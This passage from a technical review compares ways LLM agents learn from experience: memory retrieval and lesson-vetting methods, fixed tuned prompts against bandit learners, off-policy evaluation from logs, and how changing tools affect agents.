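| Nothing | 48.33 |
| Its latest attempts, right and wrong | 52.48 |
| Its latest correct attempts | 54.33 |
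| The past success that an untrained reranker prefers | 63.76 |
| The past success that CASCADE's trained reranker picks | 66.68 |

Showing the model a relevant past success accounted for 15.4 of the 18.4 points gained, and learning which success to show added 2.9. Exploration contributed only 0.31 of those 2.9 points. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the exploration bonus separately for each task. If they tuned on the same streams they report results for, a gain of 0.31 could come from picking the best of several runs.

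Learned retrieval mattered more on tasks with several steps. On multi-step questions that required web search, the untrained reranker raised success only from 50.63% to 53.29%, while CASCADE reached 66.51%. On queries to a hospital database, success was 20.75% for the model alone, 44.02% with the untrained reranker and 55.76% with CASCADE. Across all 16 tasks in the study, CASCADE beat the model alone by an average of 20.9 points.

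A better agent loop can reduce the benefit of learned retrieval. CASCADE beat the untrained version by 5.4 points in ALFWorld and 7.5 in ScienceWorld, but with ReAct as the agent, it beat the best alternative by 1.0 and 3.2 points. The cases themselves still helped, as ReAct scored about 20 points lower without them.

Guo and colleagues also compared CASCADE with updating the backbone through REINFORCE and LoRA. REINFORCE makes answers that earned a reward more likely, and LoRA limits the training to small matrices added to the model. The trained model averaged 58.93%, and CASCADE beat it on 9 of the 12 single-answer tasks. CASCADE's 7.8-point lead falls to 3.9 points without the medication recommendation task, where it scored 63.98% and the trained model 13.88%. The environment in that task reveals the correct medications after each answer, which is richer feedback than the single number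 that REINFORCE learns from.

On the same task, a low initial success rate was enough for memory to help. Qwen3-8B succeeded 5.94% of the time without memory and reached 54.88% with CASCADE. Qwen3-4B almost never succeeded, so the case bank had almost nothing to retain.

An expert could supply correct answers that a weaker model fails to produce. In one simulation, the program stored the correct answer after every task, as if an expert had fixed each mistake. This raised success on most tasks but lowered it on four, apparently because the bank grew faster than the reranker could learn to search it. In another simulation, the agent could ask for the correct answer on 10% of tasks. Asking when the reranker's best estimate was low improved CASCADE's results by a relative 8.8%, compared with 5.6% for asking at random.

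### A utility score for each memory

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use a simpler learner. Each entry in memory has three parts, which are the request that produced it, a summary of what the agent did, and a utility Q. The agent first collects the entries whose requests are similar enough to the new one. It then ranks them by

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{similarity}+\lambda\cdot Q$$

after rescaling both quantities to a common spread. The best few go into the prompt. When the task ends with reward r, the program updates every entry the model read:

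$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha(r-Q)$$

With α = 0.1, a success moves a utility of 0.5 to 0.55 and a failure moves it to 0.45. Since α stays constant, the estimate never converges. For an entry that succeeds half the time, the estimate keeps varying around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

In the tests, λ = 0.5 worked best, and ranking by similarity alone or by utility alone did worse. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks ten times, then froze the memory and tested it on new tasks. The table shows average success rates across five benchmarks for the repeated tasks and four for the new ones.

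| Method | Tenth pass over the same tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.631 | 0.709 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 0.679 | 0.765 |
| MemP, which stores procedures from past runs | 0.736 | 0.766 |
| MemRL | 0.772 | 0.794 |

On new tasks, retrieval by similarity gained 0.056 and learned utilities added another 0.029, a split similar to CASCADE's but less extreme.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether experience from other tasks helped, by limiting each task to feedback from its own earlier attempts. This lowered the share of tasks solved at least once from 0.804 to 0.714 on operating-system tasks and from 0.981 to 0.930 in ALFWorld. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the restriction made almost no difference (0.606 against 0.610). The first condition predicts this result, because those questions have little in common.

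MemRL's utility measures how often the agent succeeds after reading an entry, not how much the entry helps. An entry that comes up on easy tasks may have a utility of 0.9 even if the agent would have succeeded without it. Another might raise success on hard tasks from 10% to 50% and have a utility of only 0.5. The similarity filter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Zhang and colleagues report that success rose from 21.5% for entries with the lowest utilities to 88.1% for those with the highest, but the same pattern would appear if the high-utility entries were simply used on easier tasks. When the agent reads several entries at once, they all get the same credit, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

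CASCADE's reranker can partly avoid the first problem because its input includes both the request and the case, so it can learn that some requests are easy whichever case the agent reads.

### Whether the model uses what it reads

Higher scores with memory don't prove that the model follows the memory's content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by damaging the stored text. They studied four memory systems in nine environments, and separated raw experience (full records of past runs) from condensed experience (short lessons written from those runs).

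Removing agents' raw experience or replacing it with runs from unrelated tasks usually lowered success sharply. Condensed lessons mattered much less. ReasoningBank, a system that stores only such lessons, had lower success on all four groups of web tasks without them. But replacing their text with meaningless symbols made almost no difference, and in some cases success rose slightly. Much of the gain therefore came from something other than the lessons' meaning, perhaps just the presence of extra text.

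Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models and suggest several reasons for it. Many lessons are too vague to change a decision. The researchers also measured how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output. The lessons had little influence in any layer, and the text of the current run dominated the later layers. Some tasks also don't need outside help. On one set of 100 multi-step questions, the agent got 62 right with its normal memory and between 63 and 65 with damaged versions of that memory.

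Lessons can mislead the model. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that agents solved without lessons but failed with them. In 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Flash was distracted less often, but in half of its failures on map tasks, it jumped to a conclusion that the lesson suggested without checking the page.

These results favour storing whole solved cases, as CASCADE does, over short pieces of advice. They also fit the finding that JitRL gained a few more points when its records changed the logits than when they were placed in the prompt. However, a full record takes more space, and a badly chosen one can do more harm because it influences the model more strongly.

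### When more memory makes an agent worse

Memory methods don't reliably help strong models. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 764 WebArena tasks and averaged the results of eight attempts per task. The methods included the paper's own memory system, also called Hippo, and two existing ones, AWM, which stores routines, and ReasoningBank, which stores strategies. The "more steps" agent has no memory but may take 50 steps per attempt, while the others may take 30.

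| Method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 35.8 |
| No memory, more steps | 65.1 | 36.4 | 41.9 | 38.4 |
| AWM | 64.0 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 35.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 37.3 |
| Hippo | 72.9 | 42.5 | 46.4 | 43.6 |

AWM scored slightly below the agent without memory on all four models. ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without memory, but allowing more steps raised scores more than ReasoningBank did on every model.

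In a longer test of what happens as memory grows, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work through a stream of coding tasks and periodically tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. AWM and ReasoningBank helped at first but eventually scored below the agent without memory on both sets. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and AWM held 270, and neither scored above 62% on the early tasks or 60% on the unseen ones. Hippo held 83 entries and scored 86% on the early tasks and 82% on the unseen ones.

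Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones, and that an incorrect lesson harms the agent every time it is retrieved. Hippo tries to prevent both problems. It runs each task eight times, and a judge model labels every attempt, separating real successes from lucky ones. Hippo then compares the attempts and writes one lesson that states when it applies. Before storing the lesson, it checks related entries and deletes those the new one replaces. For a new task, the model picks one lesson from the five most similar or decides that none fits.

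Hippo's performance depended heavily on how it was allowed to change its memory. On WebArena, it scored 70.1% when it could only add entries and 54.6% when it could also rewrite existing entries freely, which was almost ten points below having no memory. In the long test, the add-only version scored 72% on early tasks and 66% on unseen ones after 400 tasks. Each set had 50 tasks, so it differed from the full version by seven tasks on one set and eight on the other.

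Lucky successes are a particular danger because a system that relies on the outcome stores them as good examples. WebArena accepts an empty reply on some tasks whose correct answer is that nothing matches. In an earlier version of Hippo, one such task led to a lesson telling the agent to reply "N/A" if it found no popular code repositories. Three later tasks did have matching repositories, but the agent replied "N/A" in all 24 attempts at them. A later version stored a search procedure instead and succeeded in all 24. That version changed two things, so the improvement can't be attributed to the judge alone. Replacing the judge with plain success labels lowered scores by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website.

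Hippo had unusually good feedback on WebArena, where its judge saw the official verdict and the reference answer. AWM and ReasoningBank received the same information during the test, so the comparison is fair, but a deployed agent wouldn't have it. Some lessons also reflect the benchmark's own conventions. After a failed question about food spending, Hippo learned to include each item's share of the shipping cost. On a later question about home decoration, this changed the agent's answer from \$260.69 to \$265.69, the official answer. The result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, is therefore more useful for judging deployment. The judge saw no correct answers there, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 81.5% to 88.5%.

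Lessons also helped much less when they came from tasks the agent never solved. On WebArena, they raised success on later tasks by 3.3 points if all eight original attempts had failed, by 13.0 if most had failed, and by 23.0 if most had succeeded. Even giving the judge the right answer doesn't fully make up for having no successful attempt to learn from.

### Trying again without learning

Memory methods often use several attempts per task, so some of their gain may come from the extra attempts. Song and colleagues measured the effect of extra attempts on four WebArena sites, using GPT-5.6 Sol without memory. On average, 64.3% of attempts succeeded, but the agent solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. They argue that any method for learning from experience should have to beat plain retries given the same feedback.

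Zhang and colleagues found that an agent without memory solved 74.3% of tasks at least once in ten passes over them. Three of the four existing memory methods they tested solved fewer, between 69.9% and 72.6%. The fourth, MemP, solved 76.0%, and MemRL solved 79.8%. MemRL's gain was 16.7 percentage points over a single attempt without memory, which solved 63.1%, but only 5.5 points over plain retries.

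Retries are limited because the agent makes some mistakes consistently. At a 64.3% success rate, eight attempts would solve nearly every task if they failed independently, but 26.4% of tasks failed all eight times, so most failures come from consistent mistakes. Stored experience can fix these. On the code-hosting site GitLab, the agent had to create a project and add members to it, and only one of eight attempts succeeded. Hippo's lesson explained that an "invite team members" link on the page opens documentation instead of the membership form. On four similar tasks, the agent failed all 32 attempts without memory and succeeded in all 32 with the lesson.

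Retries also require a reliable way to tell which attempt worked and a way to undo the others, so an agent can safely repeat a product search but not a refund. On the same four sites, a single attempt with Hippo succeeded 71.8% of the time on average, almost as often as at least one of eight attempts without it. This helps a user who gets only one attempt, though Hippo had made eight attempts at each earlier task to learn its lessons.

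### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Two recent methods test a new lesson before adding it to long-term memory. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, which writes lessons during a task, after an error or a visible change. Each lesson specifies when it applies, what to do, and what result to expect. The agent can use it from the next step, but only until the task ends.

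The program then tests a hidden copy of the lesson in later tasks. Whenever the agent takes a matching type of action, the program records the lesson's prediction and compares it with what happens. Under the basic rule, a lesson enters permanent memory once at least two tasks have supported it and at least 67% of the conclusive trials agree with it. The program can still remove the lesson later if it performs badly.

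This check is fairly weak. If the predicted result follows half of all matching actions by chance, a useless lesson passes its first two trials a quarter of the time. The agent also never reads the lesson during the trials, so they test whether the prediction comes true but not whether the advice improves the agent's choices.

StepLearn nevertheless did well over five rounds of the same tasks. With GPT-5-mini, it averaged 59.9% on WebArena-Lite and 84.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for EvoTest, the strongest alternative. Most of its ALFWorld lead was present in the first round, before any task repeated. Removing bad lessons after they entered memory clearly helped. Without this step, the ALFWorld score was 7.6 points lower, and success fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. The value of the admission check is unknown because the tests don't isolate it, and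 on web tasks the agent also reads examples of past successes that skip the check.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, use a stricter test that runs the agent with and without the lesson. Their preliminary study found that lessons often helped on closely related tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and that broad lessons did the most harm. Their method, FGSE, therefore tries each lesson on three groups of tasks:

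- Tasks where the lesson should help. The average score must rise by a set amount.
- Tasks built to expose a lesson that applies too widely. The failure rate must stay below a limit.
- Tasks the agent already solves. The average loss must stay below a limit.

If a lesson helps in the first group but fails elsewhere, FGSE can narrow the lesson's conditions once and test it again. It then stores or rejects the lesson. Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the stored lessons were harmful.

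Unlike StepLearn's trial, this test measures the lesson's effect, and it would also catch a MemRL-style memory that looks useful only because its tasks are easy. But it takes much more work. With ten tasks in each group, testing one lesson takes 60 runs, and every task needs an automatic check of success. A software team that already has a test suite could run it. A support desk would first have to build a simulated copy of its systems, since it can't repeat real customers' refunds to find out whether a note helps.

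## When a tuned fixed policy beats an online learner

A developer who has enough automatically checked tasks to test an agent's lessons could instead use those tasks to tune a fixed prompt before deployment. DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls, includes a routine for this called BootstrapFewShot. It runs the agent on a small labelled set, keeps the runs that pass the check, and adds them to the prompt as worked examples.

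*A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) compared a prompt tuned this way with two online learners. On tool use with Claude Haiku, the fixed prompt succeeded 96% of the time and the learners 60% and 62%. The learners had 729 options and at most 300 episodes, so the study tests the third condition for online learning, that there is enough feedback for the number of options.

### Paul's comparison

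At the start of a task, the learner picks a configuration of the whole agent, not a tool. A configuration fixes six settings: the style of the prompt, access to tools (never, when needed or always), which past runs the model sees, how much it plans, how it checks its answer, and how many steps it may take. Each setting has three values, so there are 3⁶ = 729 configurations. The learner then gets a reward that combines success with penalties for tokens, delay and unsupported claims.

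One learner is an ε-greedy bandit, which usually picks the configuration with the highest estimated reward and occasionally one at random. Like OLIVIA, it keeps separate weights for each option. The other learner uses REINFORCE to raise the probability of configurations that earned more than the recent average. The fixed policy uses a structured prompt, tools when needed, a brief plan and a final check, plus DSPy's worked examples.

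Paul tested them on simulated customer-database work, programming problems, and questions that require several documents. The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Random choice | Fixed prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 56 | 64 | 68 |
| | Claude Haiku | 64 | 96 | 60 | 62 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 58 | 91 | 60 | 48 |
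| Coding | Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| | Claude Haiku | 94 | 88 | 93 | 95 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 95 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| | Claude Haiku | 22 | 39 | 24 | 23 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 34 | 53 | 30 | 30 |

Paul writes that the fixed prompt "matches or beats" the learners in every domain and with every model. But a learner beats it in two of the table's nine rows, tool use with Qwen and coding with Haiku. Neither row is good evidence for learning. Each Qwen figure comes from a single run of 25 episodes, so 56%, 64% and 68% are 14, 16 and 17 successes. On coding with Haiku, random choice also beat the fixed prompt.

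The fixed prompt's wins also rest on few tasks. Each method ran 180 episodes with Haiku in each domain, in three runs of 60, but the pool held only 32 tasks. DSPy stores the model's replies, so repeating a task with the fixed prompt probably returned the stored reply, and the prompt's 96% may come from about 32 separate results. Paul doesn't specify whether the labelled tasks behind the worked examples came from the same pool. If they did, the prompt contained solutions to some of the tasks used to score it. Still, a gap of 34 points is about 11 tasks out of 32, which is hard to attribute to luck.

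The comparison with random choice is worse for the learners than the one with the fixed prompt, because each learner beat random choice in five rows and lost to it in four, which is little sign that they learned anything. Paul then gave both learners 300 episodes on tool use with Haiku, and they finished at 61% to 65%. In successive blocks of 50 episodes, the bandit's success rate was 62%, 58%, 66%, 60%, 62% and 68%, while REINFORCE's rose from 60% to 74%.

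### One bad setting and a tie-breaking bug

One setting, whether the agent gets tools, may explain most of the gap on tool use. A third of the configurations (243) withhold tools, and an agent can't complete these tasks without them. If those configurations always fail and the rest succeed 96% of the time, random choice succeeds 64% of the time, which is exactly its score with Haiku. This is a guess, because Paul doesn't break the results down by setting. If it is right, the fixed prompt won mainly because it had tools switched on, and the worked examples added little. The fifth condition also fails here, because any developer would have known to switch tools on, so a fixed policy already had that knowledge.

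The same setting caused a bug in an early trial, where the bandit scored 0% over its first five tool-use episodes. All its estimates started at zero, and ties went to the first configuration on the list, which had no tools. The bandit explored at random in only 10% of episodes, so it had a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never exploring in those five.

Paul fixed this by breaking ties at random and by starting every estimate above the highest reward seen so far. The second change, called optimistic initialisation, is standard, but it slows learning when there are 729 options. Any real reward lowers a configuration's estimate below those of the untried ones, so the bandit moves on even after a success. It would have to try nearly all 729 before deliberately going back to a good one. After 300 episodes it was still on its first pass, which would explain why its success rate stayed at the level of random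 choice.

A much simpler rule, which keeps the current configuration after a success and switches to a random one after a failure, might have done better. If two-thirds of the configurations succeed 96% of the time and the rest never do, this rule succeeds about 94% of the time in the long run.

REINFORCE had a different problem. It starts by giving each of the 729 configurations a probability of 0.0014, and a few dozen episodes hardly change that. In a companion study, *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, Paul (2026) ran each learner twice for 60 episodes with Qwen2.5-7B. REINFORCE still gave the configuration it chose an average probability of 0.0014, and reward drifted slightly downward in three of the four runs. Paul had also planned to hand tasks to a person when the learner's confidence was low, but with 729 options the confidence is always low, including on the 58% of tasks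 that REINFORCE's agent got right.

### What the sample-size bound covers

Paul attributes the result to a bound from Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*. Suppose there are M options with q weights each, and each of T observations is a noisy linear function of those weights. Majumdar proves that for any method of estimating the weights, there are true weights for which the expected squared error is at least

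$$c\,\frac{Mq}{T}$$

where c is a constant. Keeping the error below a fixed level therefore takes a number of observations proportional to M. The proof counts how many clearly different sets of weights are possible, a number that grows exponentially with Mq. Each noisy observation gives only a limited amount of information for telling them apart, so the learner needs observations in proportion to the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to Mq.

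The requirement drops to about k log M when only k of the options matter and the learner exploits this. Majumdar's method penalises the weights of all options, which drives most of them to exactly zero. With M = 729 and k = 10, k log M is about 66, ignoring constants. The result requires the relevant options to matter by a clear margin and the irrelevant ones not to resemble them. The second condition is harder to meet in real tool libraries, which often contain several tools that do the same job.

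I would not rely on this bound as much as Paul does, because it concerns estimating all the weights accurately, while an agent needs only one good option. If two-thirds of the configurations work, finding one takes a try or two, however large M is. The bound matters more when good options are rare, as in a library of 3,000 tools where only two or three suit a request. Even there, assuming that few options matter doesn't remove the need to explore. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) proves that a learner must still try each relevant option often enough to tell its effect from zero. *Sparse Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* shows that regret generally grows polynomially with the number of options even when few features of the context matter.

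Paul's learners would probably improve most if they shared what they learn between configurations. If a configuration's score is the sum of one weight for each of its six settings, a learner has 18 weights to learn for a given kind of task instead of 729 separate values. A failure without tools then lowers the score of all 243 configurations that withhold them. A plain sum misses settings that work only in combination, and a weight for every pair of values from different settings would add another 135. FABLE, which adapts an agent to one user, shares weights in this way.

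Removing options also helps. Dropping the "never" setting leaves 486 configurations. With a shortlist of ten that a developer considers sensible, each configuration would get six tries in 60 episodes.

### Starting from earlier data

A learner can also start from a policy that already works. Paul suggests starting the learners from the tuned prompt's configuration but didn't test it. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested a similar idea on a router that chooses which of three language models answers each prompt. The router is a version of LinUCB with a 26-number context. The warm-started router began with data from 8,374 other prompts that all three models had answered and a judge had scored. The table averages 20 runs over 1,824 new prompts, with no limit on cost.

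| Policy | Regret after 200 prompts | Regret after 1,824 prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.0 | 146.5 | 0.883 |
| Router, cold start | 16.2 | 87.0 | 0.916 |
| Router, warm start | 6.2 | 55.0 | 0.933 |

Even with only three options, the cold router did no better than random choice over the first 200 prompts. Part of the difference between the two routers comes from their exploration settings, which Taberner-Miller tuned separately.

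The fixed policy of always calling the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.932, better than the cold router and level with the warm one. The router therefore gains essentially nothing when cost doesn't matter. Its benefit comes from sending easier prompts to cheaper models. At one budget, it kept 92% of Gemini's quality at 2% of the cost.

The warm start adds the earlier data to LinUCB's matrices, scaled to count as a chosen number of observations. OLIVIA's starting scores count as only one. Taberner-Miller also tested the warm start with flawed data. Data from school mathematics alone, which all three models handle well, still cut the median regret from 78.2 to between 60.9 and 66.7. Data with the best and worst models swapped raised it to 106.9 when they counted as 1,000 observations, but left it at 78.2 when they counted as 10. A developer who doubts the old data can therefore give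 them a small weight, which adds little regret if they are wrong.

A language model's predictions are a riskier substitute for data. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) added a model's predicted rewards to a bandit as artificial observations. With a prompt written for the task, this cut regret by 19% on news recommendation with five options, but with a generic prompt it raised regret on both datasets tested.

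### Controls for a fair comparison

Paul's study gives the fixed policy labelled examples too. Most comparisons give feedback only to the learner, so they cannot separate the benefit of learning online from the benefit of having labels. Prompt tuning is a strong baseline for a single agent. Bai and Shi (2026) found in *MAS-PromptBench* that the GEPA optimiser improved single agents on all five tasks they compared. In systems of several agents, its effect ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, so a tuned prompt needs testing on new tasks before anyone relies on it.

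The comparison should also count every label that tuning uses, because a learner that has seen 60 episodes has had far less feedback than a prompt that took 2,000 to tune. *GEPA* (2025) reports that its optimiser matched the best scores of weight training with GRPO after only 102, 32, 6 and 179 training runs on four tasks. But the optimiser uses most of its runs to check candidate prompts, and one version used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs in total.

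A stronger backbone model can also remove a learner's advantage. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the memory methods AWM and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini. Without memory, their agent solved 55.3% of a set of WebArena tasks, more than the 53.9% that ReasoningBank had reported with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised the score from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and AWM lowered it to 54.1%.

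These results used the benchmark's own task order, which tends to put easy tasks first. Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, and in one order ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and AWM 49.1%. Both scores were well below that of the agent with no memory, even though the memory methods received the official verdict on each task.

Some of the damage came from the agent reusing bad lessons. When the map website was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula for points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent stored the trick and used it on later tasks. The earlier it stored the formula, the more often it retrieved it, so one lucky answer could change the rest of a run. On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. A comparison therefore needs several complete runs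 with the tasks in different orders, and repeating each task within one run isn't a substitute.

Another control is to give each method the same number of attempts, since Song and colleagues found that repeated attempts solved many more tasks than a single one. *Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) applied this control to agents after an optimiser had tuned their surrounding program. On three text-classification sets, the tuned agent using the small model GPT-OSS-20B beat the untuned one with one attempt per task. With 64 attempts, it solved fewer tasks than the untuned agent on one set, and its lead shrank on another. Much of the gain from tuning came from making the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. With 64 attempts, though, some correct labels are lucky guesses, so fewer retries make a cleaner test.

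A third check is to put the learner's feedback in the prompt and let the model use it. Among the methods Sun and colleagues compared with EARN was a simple version of this, which adds full transcripts of earlier episodes to the prompt and drops the oldest when they no longer fit. Every method got the same model, tasks and number of interactions. If a learner can't beat this baseline, its scoring rule adds no benefit beyond the records.

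Finally, a developer can freeze the learner after n episodes and test it on new tasks, as Jin and colleagues did with FABLE. Exploration lowers the success rate measured during learning. This loss matters to users but obscures how well the learned policy performs. Paul's table has this limitation because all its episodes come from learning runs. Testing copies frozen after 50, 100 and 200 episodes would show whether the learner was still improving. Once performance levels off, a developer in a stable setting can deploy the frozen copy as a fixed policy and stop exploring.

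### Estimating a policy from logs

Running every version on live users is slow and sometimes harmful. An agent's logs can replace some of these runs if they record how likely each choice was. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the standard method, inverse-probability weighting. Suppose the old policy π₀ handled N requests, choosing action $a_i$ in context $x_i$ and earning reward $r_i$. The estimated average reward of a new policy π is

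$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

A choice counts for more or less depending on whether the new policy would make it more or less often than the old one.

For example, suppose an agent handled 100 similar link requests, calling Bitly with probability 0.8 and URL Link Shortener with probability 0.2. The new policy would call Bitly with probability 0.1 and URL Link Shortener with probability 0.9.

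| Tool | Calls | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitly | 80 | 48 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 6 |
| URL Link Shortener | 20 | 18 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 81 |

The estimate is 87/100, or 87%, compared with 66% for the old policy. This matches the direct calculation, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90%.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely made the choices that the new one usually makes. If the agent had called URL Link Shortener with probability 0.01 and the log held one such call, that call would have a weight of 90. The estimate would be about 96% if that call succeeded and 6% if it failed.

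LinUCB leaves no usable probabilities because it always calls the tool with the highest score, which gives that tool probability 1 and every other tool probability 0. If it had called Bitly for all 100 requests and succeeded 60 times, the formula would estimate the new policy's success rate as 0.1 × 60% = 6%, however good the other tool was. A longer log may contain both tools, since LinUCB changes its choices as it learns. But it switches in response to earlier results, and the log has no record of what would have happened if it had not switched. A developer can still score the new policy with a model fitted to predict rewards, but any error in that model carries over into the estimate.

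The remedy is to add a little randomness and record it. The agent could call the top tool 90% of the time, divide the other 10% among the next few, and save the probability with each call. Irreversible actions such as refunds should not be randomized. Douglas and colleagues recommend policies like this, which favour promising options without always choosing the best one. They simulated a choice among 10,000 items where the new policy used the ten best. A log of 1,000 choices spread over the ten most promising items gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 choices spread evenly over all 10,000. But such a log gives no information about the items it leaves out.

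In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a health coach, built on a frozen Qwen3 model, that could search the web, run code or send email. They had no recorded probabilities for the logged choices, so they trained classifiers to estimate them and capped the weights at 50. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304, against 0.044 for never using one. But the 95% intervals overlapped (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198), and the data were 280 rated turns from seven students. The estimates also suggested that constant tool use harmed people with low health literacy and high confidence, but with seven students in four groups, that finding may describe only one or two of them.

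Estimating whole tasks is harder than estimating single calls because the weights multiply across calls. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of six logged calls, the run gets a weight of 64. The problem is worse for long text. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that the probability of a full reply can become vanishingly small. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the weights by training a model of the environment on the logs and running the new agent inside it, so its estimate depends on that model's accuracy.

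If an agent only produces text, a developer can also run the new policy on old requests and have a cheap judge score the replies, after calibrating the judge against a few expert labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating replies is cheap while expert grading is expensive. If the agent's tools send emails or issue refunds, the developer needs a safe copy of those tools to use this method.

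## What happens when the tools change

An estimate from old logs is valid only while the tools work as they did when the agent made those calls. The fourth condition for online learning applies the same requirement to everything a learner has stored.

Some tools break this condition much more often than others. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked, for 89 days, the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call outside tools. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries changed. Of the entries that Bharti observed often enough to compare, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

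These figures cover the registry's text, but a tool's behavior can change while its text stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently, although the researchers had kept the server versions the same. Three were weather tools returning new content, which is harmless, but one that recommends Amazon documentation ended up giving completely different responses.

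### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Fixed policy that reads the current definitions | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is new or gone | Has the current list at once, but must judge a new tool by its description | Has no data on a new tool |
| A tool's interface | Can follow the new definition if it shows the change | May repeat calls that used to work |
| A tool's quality | Keeps making the same choice | Adjusts, more slowly the more old data it holds |
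| What users want | Follows only what the request states | Serves the old preference until enough feedback arrives |

The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed policy copes well with new and missing tools. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, generated successive versions of a simulated shop. Removing tools lowered success for four of five models, and GPT-5's tool calls per task rose from 8.1 to 20.6 because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, had a language model rewrite the code of 123 real MCP servers. Removing a tool lowered scores by only 0.13 on a ten-point scale, while adding one lowered them by 0.96.

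The study designs probably explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues kept the tasks the same and mostly removed redundant tools. Li and colleagues wrote new tasks for every version, so their scores also reflect how hard those tasks were.

A learner has to try a new tool before it knows anything about that tool, and a small exploration bonus may never make it do so. Taberner-Miller solved this for a router that chooses between language models by sending each new model 20 requests regardless of its score. The router then adopted a good, cheap new model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and it rejected a bad one in every run. Twenty forced calls are practical for one new model, but not for a hundred new tools or for any tool that issues refunds. Pan and colleagues' retriever needed no forced calls when tools were added halfway through its stream, because it could start from the tools'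 descriptions.

Interface changes lowered scores even for agents that always had the current tool definitions. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower on Liu and colleagues' tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.4% lower. In one case, the new text for a train-ticket tool mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched only one station in each city, and missed trains at the other stations.

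Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to disrupted workflows, but I doubt this, because the agents had no memory of the earlier versions and so had no established workflows to disrupt. More likely, scores fell because the researchers wrote the tasks for the original tools and kept only those that suited those tools. Scores also fell, by 4.1% to 12.3%, when they switched from current servers to older releases. Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of its loss. The researchers tested the module only on the changed servers, so it may help just as much when nothing changes.

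A tool's quality can change without any change to its definition. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time, and switched the working group without notice during a 90-turn session. Although calls to the other groups failed visibly, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 39% of requests when the second switch went to a group that had not worked earlier in the session. GPT-5.5 completed 87%, mostly by calling several groups at once.

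Ye then added a prompt that told the agent to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure. Each agent got a score from 0 to 1, which was high only if nearly all its calls went to the working group after every switch. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The gains were small for Gemini (0.25 to 0.32) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15). A fixed rule can therefore handle visible failures within a session if the model follows it.

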